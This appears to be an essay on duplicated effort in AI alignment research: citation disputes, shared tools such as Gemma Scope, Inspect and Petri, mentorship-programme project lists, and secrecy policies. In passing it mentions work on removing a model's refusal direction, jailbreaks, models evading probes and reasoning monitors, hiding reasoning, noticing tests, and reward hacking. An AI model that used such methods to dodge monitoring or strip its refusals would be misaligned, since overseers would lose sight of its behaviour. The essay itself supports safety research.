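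The refusal group replied that they had read that section carefully before posting. They had concluded that its direction tracked whether a request was harmful and could not be what made the model refuse, because it still classified requests with 90% accuracy when a jailbreak had gotten the model to comply. They had not seen the demonstration, which covered one prompt on one model, and its result isn't in the paper. When they tried simply subtracting the direction, they could not get models to comply reliably and still write coherently.

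One edit is algebraically a special case of the other, but they differ in an important way. Subtracting a fixed amount $\alpha r$ changes every activation by the same amount, whereas the group's edit removes each activation's whole component along $r$. If two activations have components of 1 and 5 along $r$, subtracting 3 leaves −2 and 2, while the group's edit leaves both at zero. Whether this difference matters in practice has to be tested. Zou and Hendrycks had tried projection and thought it wasn't worth the complication. Another researcher, who had published an even earlier post on steering models away from refusal, thought the new work was a real advance on both, partly because it covered many models and could make the change permanent by editing the weights.

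The two sides settled the citation question within days. The refusal group apologised for the omission, added a related work section that cited the earlier paper, and removed a note on how to cite their post, to make clear that it was an informal write-up. They still denied that the work was the same. Hendrycks wrote that a fair citation in the eventual paper would resolve the matter, and that the omission wasn't a big deal if the post was only a rough draft. Part of the dispute came from a misunderstanding. Hendrycks added the request for a citation only after the group had replied to the original objection, so their first reply addressed the accusation of duplication.

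Most of the refusal work probably wasn't duplicated effort, since a reliable method tested on many models is much more useful than one successful prompt. The sign reversal comes closest to rediscovery. The group could have found it in the code repository, but they didn't think to look there because the paper didn't mention it.

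## Shared software and published model components

Lists, agendas and early posts only help people who read them and find the right entry. Shared tools reduce duplicated programming even when no group knows what the others are studying, because groups with different questions often need the same software. Suppose no two of the 30 groups in the earlier example work on the same project. If each still spends four weeks writing code to run its models and record the results, the field spends 120 weeks on 30 versions of much the same program. If one team spent 30 weeks on a good version and the other 29 took a week each to learn it, the total would be 59 weeks.

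### Gemma Scope

Sparse autoencoders are good candidates for sharing because they take a lot of computing power to train but little to use. In August 2024 Google DeepMind released a large set for its open Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. They cover three places in every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The project used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

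The team also avoided repeating its own work by storing Gemma 2's activations instead of regenerating them. Storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than running the model once more, and several training runs could read the same stored copy at once.

The release saved computing power overall only if outside groups would otherwise have used as much in total to train their own autoencoders, which seems unlikely. The 2,000 autoencoders each took, on average, about 0.01% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, though the largest took far more. A group that needed only one could often have trained its own. The bigger benefit is probably that the release made new projects possible. Tracing how a model carries out a task step by step can require autoencoders at every layer, and few outside groups would have had the computing power to train them.

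Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The release has four autoencoders for each of three places in every layer. The five sizes have 188 layers in total, so the base and chat versions together have about 4,500 autoencoders, not counting extra variants. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) also describes transcoders, which imitate the computation inside a layer, and components that span several layers. One team's new training technique fixed some flaws that researchers had found in the first set, and everyone who switched to the new set got those fixes.

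Someone who downloads an autoencoder still has to find out what its features respond to. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom announced in March 2024, lets people look this up in a browser. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), its demonstration for the new release, focuses on safety-relevant features in the largest chat model. The site now hosts other tools too, including one on its *Gemma-3-12B* page for examining attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words.

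Outside researchers use these components. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how fine-tuning affects a model. According to Google DeepMind, the first release enabled research on hallucination, on secrets a model knows, and on training safer models. McDougall and colleagues say they made the second set because of a surge of work with sparse autoencoders. Although the team has shifted away from fundamental research on the method, the team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it hopes the components will still be useful to others.

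### TransformerLens and the libraries around it

An earlier shared tool, TransformerLens, is a library for reading and changing a model's activations. Neel Nanda originally developed it, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review from July, still calls it a key practical tool. Its developers fitted every supported model into the library's own single transformer implementation, so researchers could write an experiment once and run it on many models. But Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each new architecture took a lot of work to add, and that any difference from the original model could cause bugs. Support for new models fell behind the field.

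NNsight, a newer library, instead uses the original model code from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. This preserves each model's behaviour exactly, but the same part can have different names in different models. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives those parts common names in more than 50 model variants. TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, also keeps the Hugging Face code and puts a uniform interface around it. It supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out.

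Larson says the redesign took more than a year, so it was already under way when Dumas published nnterp in November 2025. The two efforts overlapped, even though the tool was meant to save others from duplicating work. The overlap probably wasted little effort, since nnterp is small and builds on NNsight.

Other libraries also overlap. *Interpreto* (2025) presents a library that combines two kinds of explanation because existing libraries often split them across packages. Users of the older packages now have one more to compare. Developers sometimes reduce overlap by removing features. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer removed a recently added feature for working with sparse autoencoders and directed its users to SAELens, a separate library by Bloom.

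Groups can share hardware too. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs NNsight experiments remotely on models it keeps loaded, so researchers don't each have to host a large model. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart that duplicates some infrastructure but is compatible with NDIF, so users won't have to rewrite their experiments.

### Inspect and Inspect Evals

Most tests of AI models need the same basic software, which gives the model each task, lets it use tools, runs any code it writes in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and scores the result. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect, a framework that provides this software, in May 2024, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has ready-made versions of published tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced the collection as a joint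 project with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. By May 2026 it had more than 120 evaluations, containing over 200 tasks.

Some organisations replaced their own software with Inspect. Apollo Research had a framework designed for its own tests but switched after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives "avoiding duplication of effort" as the first reason. Apollo had also found it painful to convert its tests into whatever framework a partner used. But it expected to lose some control over design decisions, wait longer for new features and perhaps spend weeks converting old tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed its own system, Vivaria, in 2023, but its *Vivaria* page now recommends Inspect for new projects. The research group Epoch AI also runs its evaluations on Inspect.

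Until 2026, volunteers did much of the work of adding tests to the collection. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one manager oversaw five to ten engineers. Before coding, each contributor wrote a plan for the manager and another volunteer to review. Volunteers worked in pairs and checked each other's versions on part of the data. Reviewers read logs to check that a model could complete the tasks and hadn't failed because of a broken tool. They also ran leading models on the test and checked that the scores were within 5% of the original results.

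That last check could catch large errors but not small ones. To limit costs, contributors often used a random sample, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the data. Suppose a model's true score is 70% and the sample has 100 questions. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 4.6 \text{ percentage points},$$

so a perfect copy of the test would miss the true score by more than five points about 28% of the time. A copy that was wrong by three points would often pass. Larger mismatches were fairly common, and Abbas and colleagues attribute this to papers that leave out details such as the exact model settings.

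The Inspect Evals collection stopped accepting code for new tests on 8 May 2026. According to its *About the Register*, maintaining everything in one package had become unsustainable. Different tests needed conflicting versions of other software, and full quality checks on every submission slowed contributors down too much. Authors now keep a test in their own repository and submit a short file that points to an exact version of the code. The collection's documentation lists each submitted test with instructions for running it.

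Inspect Evals automatically rejects any test whose name is already taken. Claude then reviews the submission, checks whether the description matches the code, and points out existing tests with similar names. Authors can go ahead despite a similar name if they acknowledge the warning. These checks may help users avoid confusion, but they come too late to save an author from writing a second version of an existing test.

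The register makes tests easier to share but leaves users to do more of the checking. Most quality checks no longer block a submission, though the maintainers plan to display more of the results. The maintainers have become stricter about the code they still look after. Since at least version 0.30.0, from 23 November 2026, they have accepted changes only from pre-approved contributors, according to Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else can report a problem and upload logs that show it. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection.

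### When groups write their own versions of a test

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four libraries that include GPQA-Diamond and finds that each words the instructions differently, even though the benchmark has only 198 multiple-choice questions and should be one of the easiest to copy consistently. The libraries' default temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are, range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on an open OpenAI model and got average scores from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences weren't statistically significant. Writing four versions duplicated some programming but did little visible harm to the results.

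The choice of software matters much more in tests where a model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, changing only the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If two companies use different scaffolds and their published scores differ by less than this, a reader can't tell from the scores which model is better.

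The machine running a test can also affect the score, so two groups could run identical code and get different results. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, strict memory limits can stop a program after a momentary spike in memory use, even if it would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic notes that the official leaderboard uses a more lenient system. Copying the original code can also carry over its bugs, which Abbas and colleagues found in some reference implementations.

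METR's switch to Inspect gave it an unusually direct comparison of two systems. It ran the same tasks on both and estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Model | Vivaria, minutes | Inspect, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
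| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The estimates are very uncertain, and for each model the ranges from the two systems overlap. But when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold drew slightly better performance from these two models. The overall effect was small, and three models that METR also ran on its newer set of tasks had very similar time horizons in both systems. METR could make this comparison only because it had a second system, so retiring Vivaria saves engineering work but makes similar checks on future models harder.

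Groups that use the same code may still repeat the same runs. Abbas and colleagues say that organisations waste computing power by reproducing each other's evaluation results, and suggest a shared database of trusted logs. When a test needs a lot of computing power, sharing logs could save more of it than sharing code does. Groups would still need some independent runs, because a single faulty log could mislead everyone who relied on it.

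### Petri

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates a broader kind of test. One AI model, the auditor, tests the target model in a simulated scenario, and another scores the transcript for signs of misalignment such as deception. The first study, *Petri*, tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions and found several kinds of bad behaviour. Other groups can reuse these instructions or write new ones without building their own auditor. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and ways to make the tests more realistic.

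Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri's third version lets users change the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with a model's real system prompt and scaffold, so that the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested.

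In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also works on Inspect. The company wanted people to see the results as neutral, which is difficult when a lab controls the tool that tests its own models. Anthropic and a government institute could still miss the same problems if both use the same judge model.

### Who does the maintenance

Researchers get credit for the papers they write with a shared tool, but its maintainers often struggle to get paid. In 2025 Arcadia Impact, which then managed Inspect Evals, sought funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. In *Inspect Evals*, an appeal for $50,000, Arcadia Impact said the team was on track to have at most two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to respond to users promptly. The appeal reached its target with help from Nanda and from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research,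 who both thought a larger funder should take over.

The shortage of maintainers brought back some duplication. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported problems with the tests, including undetected cheating and badly configured tools. Users didn't fully trust the shared versions, so they ran their own quality checks, which a few more maintainers could have done once for everyone. Arcadia Impact said these separate checks wasted time and duplicated effort.

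Individual contributors can be in an even weaker position. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* describes an independent developer's work on a short grant. Meridian Labs based one of its packages, and part of another, on the developer's code. The developer was still looking for long-term funding and suggested a further $10,000 to cover the next month. TransformerLens has changed its main maintainer at least twice, most recently in February 2026, and its developers also asked for temporary funding to finish the redesign (Manifund, *TransformerLens bridge funding*).

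### One bug in many experiments

Suppose ten groups need the same test, and any version has a 10% chance of a serious bug. On average, one group gets a wrong result whether they write separate versions or share one. If they write separate versions, the other groups' results will probably disagree with the wrong one, and someone may investigate. If they share one, there is a 10% chance that all ten groups get wrong results that agree with each other. Shared code should have fewer bugs because more people use and inspect it, but the remaining bugs are harder to notice.

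In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, layers of Qwen and Llama models began to return their activations directly, instead of inside a package of outputs. Code that took the first item from the package could now get the activations for only the first text in a batch, without an error message. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Automatic tests in nnterp caught the problem on the first day, so in this case a competing library was a useful check.

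A similar error in a safety test could affect government work. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, on the one in Inspect Evals, according to a UK AI Security Institute employee quoted by Arcadia Impact. This saved CAISI from starting from scratch, but any mistake it missed would have carried over. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that a central collection could lead everyone to overlook the same capabilities.

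### Choosing questions that fit the tool

The evidence that tools influence what researchers study is mostly indirect. Lieberum and colleagues observed that studies of sparse autoencoders in more modern models had usually looked at a single layer, when training a full set was too expensive for most groups. With Gemma Scope, groups could afford to study other questions, but only in Gemma models. A group that wants to study a different family must either pay to train its own autoencoders or choose another method, so many will probably study Gemma even when another family would suit their question better.

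TransformerLens had a similar limitation. Larson hopes the new version will close the gap between the models it supports and the "models people want to study". This suggests that some researchers had been studying supported models instead of the ones they preferred.

Training materials can extend a tool's influence. ARENA, a course that teaches technical skills for alignment research, used the first Gemma Scope, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the course will switch its material to the new version. Newcomers will therefore practise on sparse autoencoders after the team that made them has moved on to other work. They may learn useful general skills, but they will also find it easier to propose another autoencoder project than one that needs new software.

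Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to tests with citations, existing results for a leading model and a well-known source. It generally excludes an individual's unpublished tests. These rules make implementations easier to check, but they also make established tests easier to run than new ones. The register no longer requires tests to meet these rules, so it may help new tests find users, though those users will have less assurance that the tests work.

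## Project lists in mentorship programmes

Many newcomers do their first alignment research in mentorship programmes, which start dozens of short projects at once, often on topics the field is currently discussing. SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) doesn't require research experience, and many participants have none, according to SPAR's *Connecting rising talent with expertise to tackle risks from AI*. Newcomers like these are unlikely to notice that a project repeats a paper from the previous year, so their mentor or the programme has to check for this.

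The number of SPAR projects has also grown quickly, from 46 in spring 2025 to more than 80 announced for that autumn (SPAR, 2025) and 137 on the public list for spring 2026.

### How three programmes choose projects

SPAR asks mentors to propose projects and then lets applicants choose among them. For the spring 2026 round, mentors applied between 5 November and 5 December 2025. SPAR planned to open applications on 17 December, two months before research began, with a public list of each project's title, summary, topic tags and mentors. According to SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, a project should fit into three months, fall within the programme's focus areas and have a clear theory of how it would reduce catastrophic risk. SPAR does not list novelty among these criteria. However, junior graduate students and MATS fellows who want to mentor must propose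 something close to their existing research. This probably helps them avoid duplicating work, because they are more likely to know the recent papers.

SPAR also tries to spread applicants across its projects. In autumn 2025 its most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. A badge now marks projects with fewer applications, though SPAR warns that their places can fill up fast once people see the badge. The badge does not prevent two mentors from proposing the same project.

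AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme, builds teams around project proposals. Its 11th edition, from January to April 2026, had 27 projects. Teams normally have three to five people, so about 80 to 135 people took part if most teams were that size. Applicants get more help with their proposals than at SPAR. The programme promised everyone who applied on time at least one call with an organiser, and former project leads and a few trusted advisers also comment on drafts. The organisers planned to post the accepted proposals on 25 October 2025, eleven weeks before work started.

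AI Safety Camp judges proposals on how they would make the world safer, the quality of the plan, possible harms and the person leading the project. It tells applicants that they can use other people's ideas as long as they cite them. Applicants use the camp's template to list the people or writings that influenced their proposal, but it has no section on similar work or on who else might be doing it. A well-informed adviser could still spot an overlap. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, a funding appeal from January 2026, Ellen promises "more rigorous evaluation of research assumptions" in future applications. That might include checking whether anyone has already tested an idea, but Ellen doesn't mention overlap.

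MATS organises its work by mentor, so there is no public list of projects to check beforehand. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that round, the programme's largest so far. Applicants can read about each mentor's research area, but many projects are worked out only after the fellows arrive. The mentors of one stream in the autumn round warned that they didn't yet know exactly what the project would be.

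People inside MATS can see more of its projects than outsiders can. At the start of the summer round, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects to the fellows in one large stream. The fellows then had about a week to try some out, so two researchers with the same idea could find out before anyone had spent more than a few days on it. MATS's *Autumn 2026* also describes research managers who meet most fellows and mentors weekly and help with "project coordination". MATS doesn't explain what this covers, but someone who follows several projects every week is well placed to notice when two of them start to overlap.

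| | SPAR, spring 2026 | AI Safety Camp, 11th edition | MATS, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 137 projects | 27 projects | 120 fellows, 100 mentors |
| Public before work starts | Summaries, tags and mentors | Full proposals | Mentors' research areas |
| Who assesses projects | SPAR staff | Organisers, with comments from former leads and advisers | Mainly the mentors |
| Stated check against existing work | None | None, but proposers must cite borrowed ideas | None |
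| Record afterwards | Regular reports, a Demo Day and selected papers | Outputs listed by project | Research plans, talks and posters |

A mentor who supervises two similar projects can easily coordinate them. In the summer 2025 round, MATS (2025) lists separate posters by Victor Gillioz and Ariana Azarbal on changing training prompts to reduce reward hacking. Alex Turner mentored both, and they later wrote the recontextualization paper together. In the same round, a team under Tomek Korbak studied whether models can control their written reasoning, while Wen Xing, under Erik Jenner, studied whether models can obscure it on purpose. Both wanted to know whether a model could evade someone monitoring its reasoning. The posters don't show whether the two teams discussed their work with each other.

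### Counting overlaps in one list

The count below estimates how much overlap is visible in SPAR's public project list for spring 2026. Two projects match if their summaries describe the same specific phenomenon or method and much the same question about it, so that an early result from one team would probably change what the other did next. The count excludes projects on governance, biosecurity and computer security.

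| Narrow question | Projects | Shared mentor |
|---|---|---|
| When do models realise they are being tested, and what should testers do about it? | 3 | No |
| When do inoculation prompting and recontextualization work, and how can they be improved? | 3 | Yes, on all three |
| Can AI agents interpret the circuits inside a model? | 2 | No |
| Can steering vectors change how easy a model's written reasoning is to monitor? | 2 | No |
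| Why do models hide their reasoning? | 2 | No |
| Where are the flaws in the documents that specify how a model should behave? | 2 | No |

Fourteen of SPAR's 137 projects, or about 10%, match at least one other. Matching projects can divide a topic usefully, so this figure is not a measure of duplicated effort. The clearest example is three projects on inoculation prompting and a related technique, recontextualization. One looks for the drawbacks of inoculation prompting, another tries to predict when it will work, and the third studies recontextualization. Daniel Tan, who led one of the 2025 inoculation papers, is a mentor on all three, so he could see all the work and divide it sensibly.

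The other 11 matching projects share no mentor with the projects they match. The two most similar are probably those on steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Iván Arcuschin Moreno's project tries to make models write down more of the factors behind their answers. Shivam Raval's looks for vectors that control how well monitoring works, partly to show that deceptive reasoning can be made to look faithful. Reversing the sign of a vector that makes reasoning more open might make reasoning less open, so each team could have started from the other's vectors.

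The projects on evaluation awareness overlap less. Qiyao Wei asks how to measure it and when to expect it, Damiano Fornasiere and Mirko Bronzi ask what causes it and how to reduce it, and Santiago Aranguri wants better evaluations that also deal with reward hacking. All three projects need a reliable way to tell when a model thinks it is being tested, which is the work they were most likely to duplicate.

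The count depends heavily on the rule used for counting. SPAR's own "Chain of thought" tag, for work on models' written reasoning, covers six projects, only four of which are in the table. Each summary is only a few sentences long, so two projects that look alike may use different models and methods. Some entries aren't single projects, such as one that offers forty candidate ideas and another that invites applicants to bring their own. Mentors can also turn down every applicant, so some of the 137 may never have started.

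Growth in the number of projects matters more than the exact number of matches. The table contains ten matching pairs out of the 9,316 possible pairs among 137 projects. At the same rate, the 46 projects in spring 2025 would have had about one match among 1,035 possible pairs. Tripling the number of projects therefore multiplies the expected number of matches by about nine, unless the new projects cover new topics. Some do, such as those in biosecurity, which SPAR added in 2026.

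### What the list misses

Three teams were building agents to interpret circuits, but SPAR's list includes only two of them because the third was at AI Safety Camp. There, Konstantinos Krampis led a project in which AI agents collect attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's features influence one another on a given prompt, and look for recurring patterns. In Georg Lange's SPAR project, agents read the same kind of graph and explain the important parts. In Sriram Balasubramanian's SPAR project, agents would use circuits to catch unsafe behaviour as it happens. The projects have different goals, but each needs an agent that can make sense of a very large graph.

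They could have found each other in time. If both programmes kept to their schedules, Krampis's proposal was public before SPAR's mentor applications opened, and SPAR's list was public almost four weeks before the camp's projects began. The programmes then overlapped for about nine weeks. Someone only had to read both lists, which have 164 entries in total, but neither programme assigns anyone to do this.

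Probes, which can monitor a model's activations, are another example. Rohan Gupta's SPAR project tests how well models can hide their thoughts from probes. Adrians Skapars's project at the camp covers several ways that probes fail, including when a model tries to evade them. Alex Terre had already reported at MATS in August 2025 that models can learn to evade activation monitors they haven't seen before. Neither project is necessarily redundant, since one result on a few models leaves plenty to test, but both teams would have benefited from starting with Terre's result.

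Some projects in different programmes are similar because the same person leads them. Justin Shenk led projects in both SPAR and the camp on detecting how far ahead a model is planning, and Joël Christoph led projects in both on markets for permits to train large models. A person who runs both teams can give them different parts of the problem. Christoph's camp project focuses on what happens when monitoring is unreliable, while his SPAR project starts with a survey of existing proposals.

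Lists of plans also go out of date once work starts. Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper's MATS poster describes how they used sabotage tasks to train a monitor for scheming, then tested it on reward hacking in programming problems. They later switched to synthetic data and a monitor that sees only a model's actions, so a list from the first week would have described a different project. At the camp, Jonathan Kallay's project on putting consumer pressure on AI companies has an initial plan, but the team will negotiate the actual one, according to the project's summary for applicants.

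Other programmes add more lists to read. LASR Labs, where teams of three or four write a paper in 13 weeks, will run from 11 January to 9 April 2027. ERA:AI (2026) advertises a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge entirely within those dates. The public lists also leave out work inside AI companies, even when a company's staff mentor some of the projects.

None of the three programmes describes a shared project database, a joint Slack channel or regular meetings between their research managers, though staff may coordinate privately. The arrangements they do describe mostly operate within one programme. For example, Matt Farr's project on AI systems that move to architectures that are harder to interpret was meant to share some meetings, people and resources with two other projects at the camp. SPAR's Demo Day attracts researchers from MATS, METR and Redwood, but it comes at the end, when the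 work is mostly done.

People who move between programmes probably do more to connect them. At least nine people who presented work at the end of MATS's summer 2025 round were SPAR mentors the following spring. Four of them, Azarbal, Gillioz, Wei and Xing, mentored projects counted in the table above. They would have known what their MATS cohort had tried, including attempts that didn't lead to a paper, but this doesn't help mentors who weren't in that cohort.

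### Nobody seems to measure it

None of the three programmes appears to publish a measure of duplicated effort. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in alignment, transparency or security, and that its fellows have produced more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations. A paper counts towards the publication total even if another team had the same result first.

Outsiders could use published records of finished work to look for overlap. AI Safety Camp lists outputs by project, and MATS publishes its posters. MATS (2026) reports that "several teams" in the 87-fellow winter round worked on whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is thinking. The summary doesn't show how much those teams repeated one another's experiments, and only someone who knows the subject could work this out from the posters.

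The programmes could collect better data with little extra effort. SPAR already requires written reports, so it could ask each team whether it found another group working on the same question, when it found out, and what it changed as a result. The answers would miss overlaps that teams never discovered, but they would show how often a project list or a conversation revealed an overlap early enough for a team to adjust.

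### Repeating a result as training

A programme might reasonably argue that duplication matters less when its main purpose is to train people. SPAR recommends replicating papers as a solid start for applicants who want to do independent research. A known result gives beginners something to check their work against. If their numbers don't match, they can look for a bug, whereas on a new question they may not be able to tell a bug from a real finding.

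But this only works if the team knows about the earlier result. A team that repeats it unknowingly can't compare its numbers with the original, and may spend three months on a question it could have settled in two weeks. It also misses practice in finding and building on existing work, a large part of what a new researcher needs to learn.

A SPAR participant who works 5 to 20 hours a week for 13 weeks spends 65 to 260 hours on a project, and the mentor spends another 26 to 130. Reproducing a known result in the first two weeks would take only 10 to 40 of the participant's hours and leave 11 weeks for new work. Training is a weaker reason to accept duplicated projects at MATS, where the summer 2027 programme offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing power for about three months of full-time work. It is also a weaker reason when a mentor proposes a project because they need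 the answer for their own research, since they could have read it in someone else's paper.

Repeating a result is good training when the team does it on purpose, keeps it short and labels it as a replication. A programme could encourage this by asking each mentor to name the closest existing work and say whether the project will repeat or extend it. At SPAR, this would add one line to each proposal, and applicants new to the field would know which paper to read first.

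## Informal channels, and a proposed private exchange that found no users

Programme lists leave out work that nobody wants to announce. Researchers mostly hear about that work from people they already know, who may mention an idea before starting on it.

Circulated drafts are the easiest channel to trace, because authors thank their readers. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) thanks eight named outsiders, including Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The interim report on sparse autoencoders, which Sharkey and colleagues wrote at Conjecture, thanks Bricken, who later worked on the method at Anthropic.

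Other channels leave less of a record. A MATS fellow with a supervisor at a lab can learn in one meeting that the lab tried an idea and dropped it. Researchers can also learn this at a workshop, or over lunch in an office that several groups share. People also take what they know to new jobs, as Sharkey did when moving from Conjecture to Apollo Research. A confidentiality agreement may stop them from explaining why an approach failed, but they can still avoid repeating it.

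Even well-connected groups can be unaware of each other's work, as the inoculation prompting groups were, but people without connections are worse off. In the comments on *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a 2022 post by a researcher who writes as porby, a newcomer with a first grant asked how to get feedback on ideas that might be risky to publish. An established researcher could have asked a trusted colleague. The newcomer kept a running log in a Slack channel, where a mentor could look in at any time, but didn't know whom to invite. porby suggested emailing people politely, joining a programme such as AI Safety Camp or MATS, or possibly creating a register of people willing to answer occasional questions. For work that might be dangerous, porby sometimes advised doing something else, and had dropped several projects for that reason.

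### Two policies for keeping results private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, stopped publishing most of its research in 2018. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* announced a policy of keeping results inside the organisation unless someone decides to release them, usually because they expect a specific safety benefit.

MIRI had noticed its researchers shying away from ideas whose risks they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long approval process. The policy let them share ideas with colleagues before assessing the danger. MIRI also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of time and helped few people.

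The strongest argument for secrecy is that nobody can reliably predict what a theoretical insight will lead to, and publication can't be undone. MIRI illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic puts bounds on a computer's rounding errors but doesn't make any calculation faster, so an alignment result like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't classify photos of cats on its own, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI doubted that it could tell in advance which kind of result it had.

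But a secret result can't make anyone else's AI system safer, and far fewer people can find its mistakes. MIRI wasn't training the most capable models, so its work had to reach the people who were. The argument for publishing seems stronger for most alignment results, because few of them would help anyone train a more powerful model. There is still a good case for keeping secret a trick that makes training much faster.

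MIRI accepted that delay had drawbacks. The longer it waited, the more likely it was that someone else would find the same thing, "thereby wasting time on duplicated efforts". The announcement contains a possible example, in which Nate Soares, who led MIRI, mentions having found a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem. This is roughly the problem of how an AI system could justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way, and MIRI had put it on its public agenda in 2014. The solution was to appear in a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". The mention was useful even without the solution, because a reader working on the problem now knew to write to Soares before going further. Most results under the policy would not have been announced even to this extent.

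MIRI invited people who cared about the same questions to get in touch, consider joining the staff, or come and talk at one of its workshops, so closing the public channel made informal channels more important.

Conjecture's policy, from July 2022, was narrower, covering only information that could speed up the development of very capable AI, such as code or a theory for training networks faster. It was also more procedural, with staff marking every project as secret, private or public. A secret project had an exact list of people who knew about it, while a private one could be open to whole groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation. To explain why such lists were needed, Conjecture calculated that if 30 people each have a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that they all do so is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%.

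At Conjecture, one senior person, the infohazard coordinator, could see every secret and private project. An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading. Conjecture listed avoiding redundant projects among its reasons for sharing information internally, and the coordinator was supposed to know what the company was working on and what it had chosen not to work on. When two organisations collaborated on a secret project, both coordinators had access to it.

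That probably worked well against duplication inside Conjecture, but it did little for anyone outside. Staff could say only that they had a secret project, and the company preferred that outsiders not know how many there were. Even an interest in using a published technique to train networks faster counted as sensitive, because it might draw attention to the technique. Members of a project could agree on a list of facts they were free to share more widely. Putting the project's general topic on that list would often have been enough to warn another group.

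### porby's hub

porby thought Conjecture's rules dealt with containing information but left out coordination, and described three people whom no existing system would help. One is an independent researcher who stumbles on a trick that makes models train extremely fast. It might be valuable for safety, but the researcher has no trusted contacts and telling the wrong person could be disastrous. Another wants to start a project that touches on an obscure capability technique and can't find any related alignment work. Perhaps nobody has tried it, or perhaps the people who have are keeping quiet for the same reason. The third works at a large technology company that has found something relevant to alignment. The company has no commercial reason to pursue the finding and won't publish it, because it might reveal a future product.

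The second person has exactly the problem of duplicated effort. Asking publicly whether anyone has done the work would reveal the idea.

porby's answer was an independent hub for any alignment work that wasn't obviously safe to make public. Anyone could submit a question, a paper, a dataset or code. Reading was much harder. Each reader needed explicit approval, and only a handful would see the most sensitive material. Permissions couldn't simply go up in levels, because a company might trust a reader in every respect except that they worked for a competitor. Readers would also sign contracts, since companies would want a legal guarantee of secrecy.

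Most contributors couldn't search the hub, so some readers would have to do it for them. If two people submitted similar projects, a reader who could see both would tell them about the overlap, or at least steer one elsewhere. porby hoped this would be manageable in such a small field.

porby also considered what could go wrong. Some companies might regard an employee who had read a rival's secrets as legally tainted and keep their staff away. A safe place for risky results might encourage people to produce more of them, though porby thought the people most affected would be those who were already careful. A commenter wanted an encrypted or offline library so that future AI systems couldn't train on the field's plans. porby agreed that keeping sensitive text out of training data was cheap and worthwhile, but wouldn't make the hub much harder to use for that purpose.

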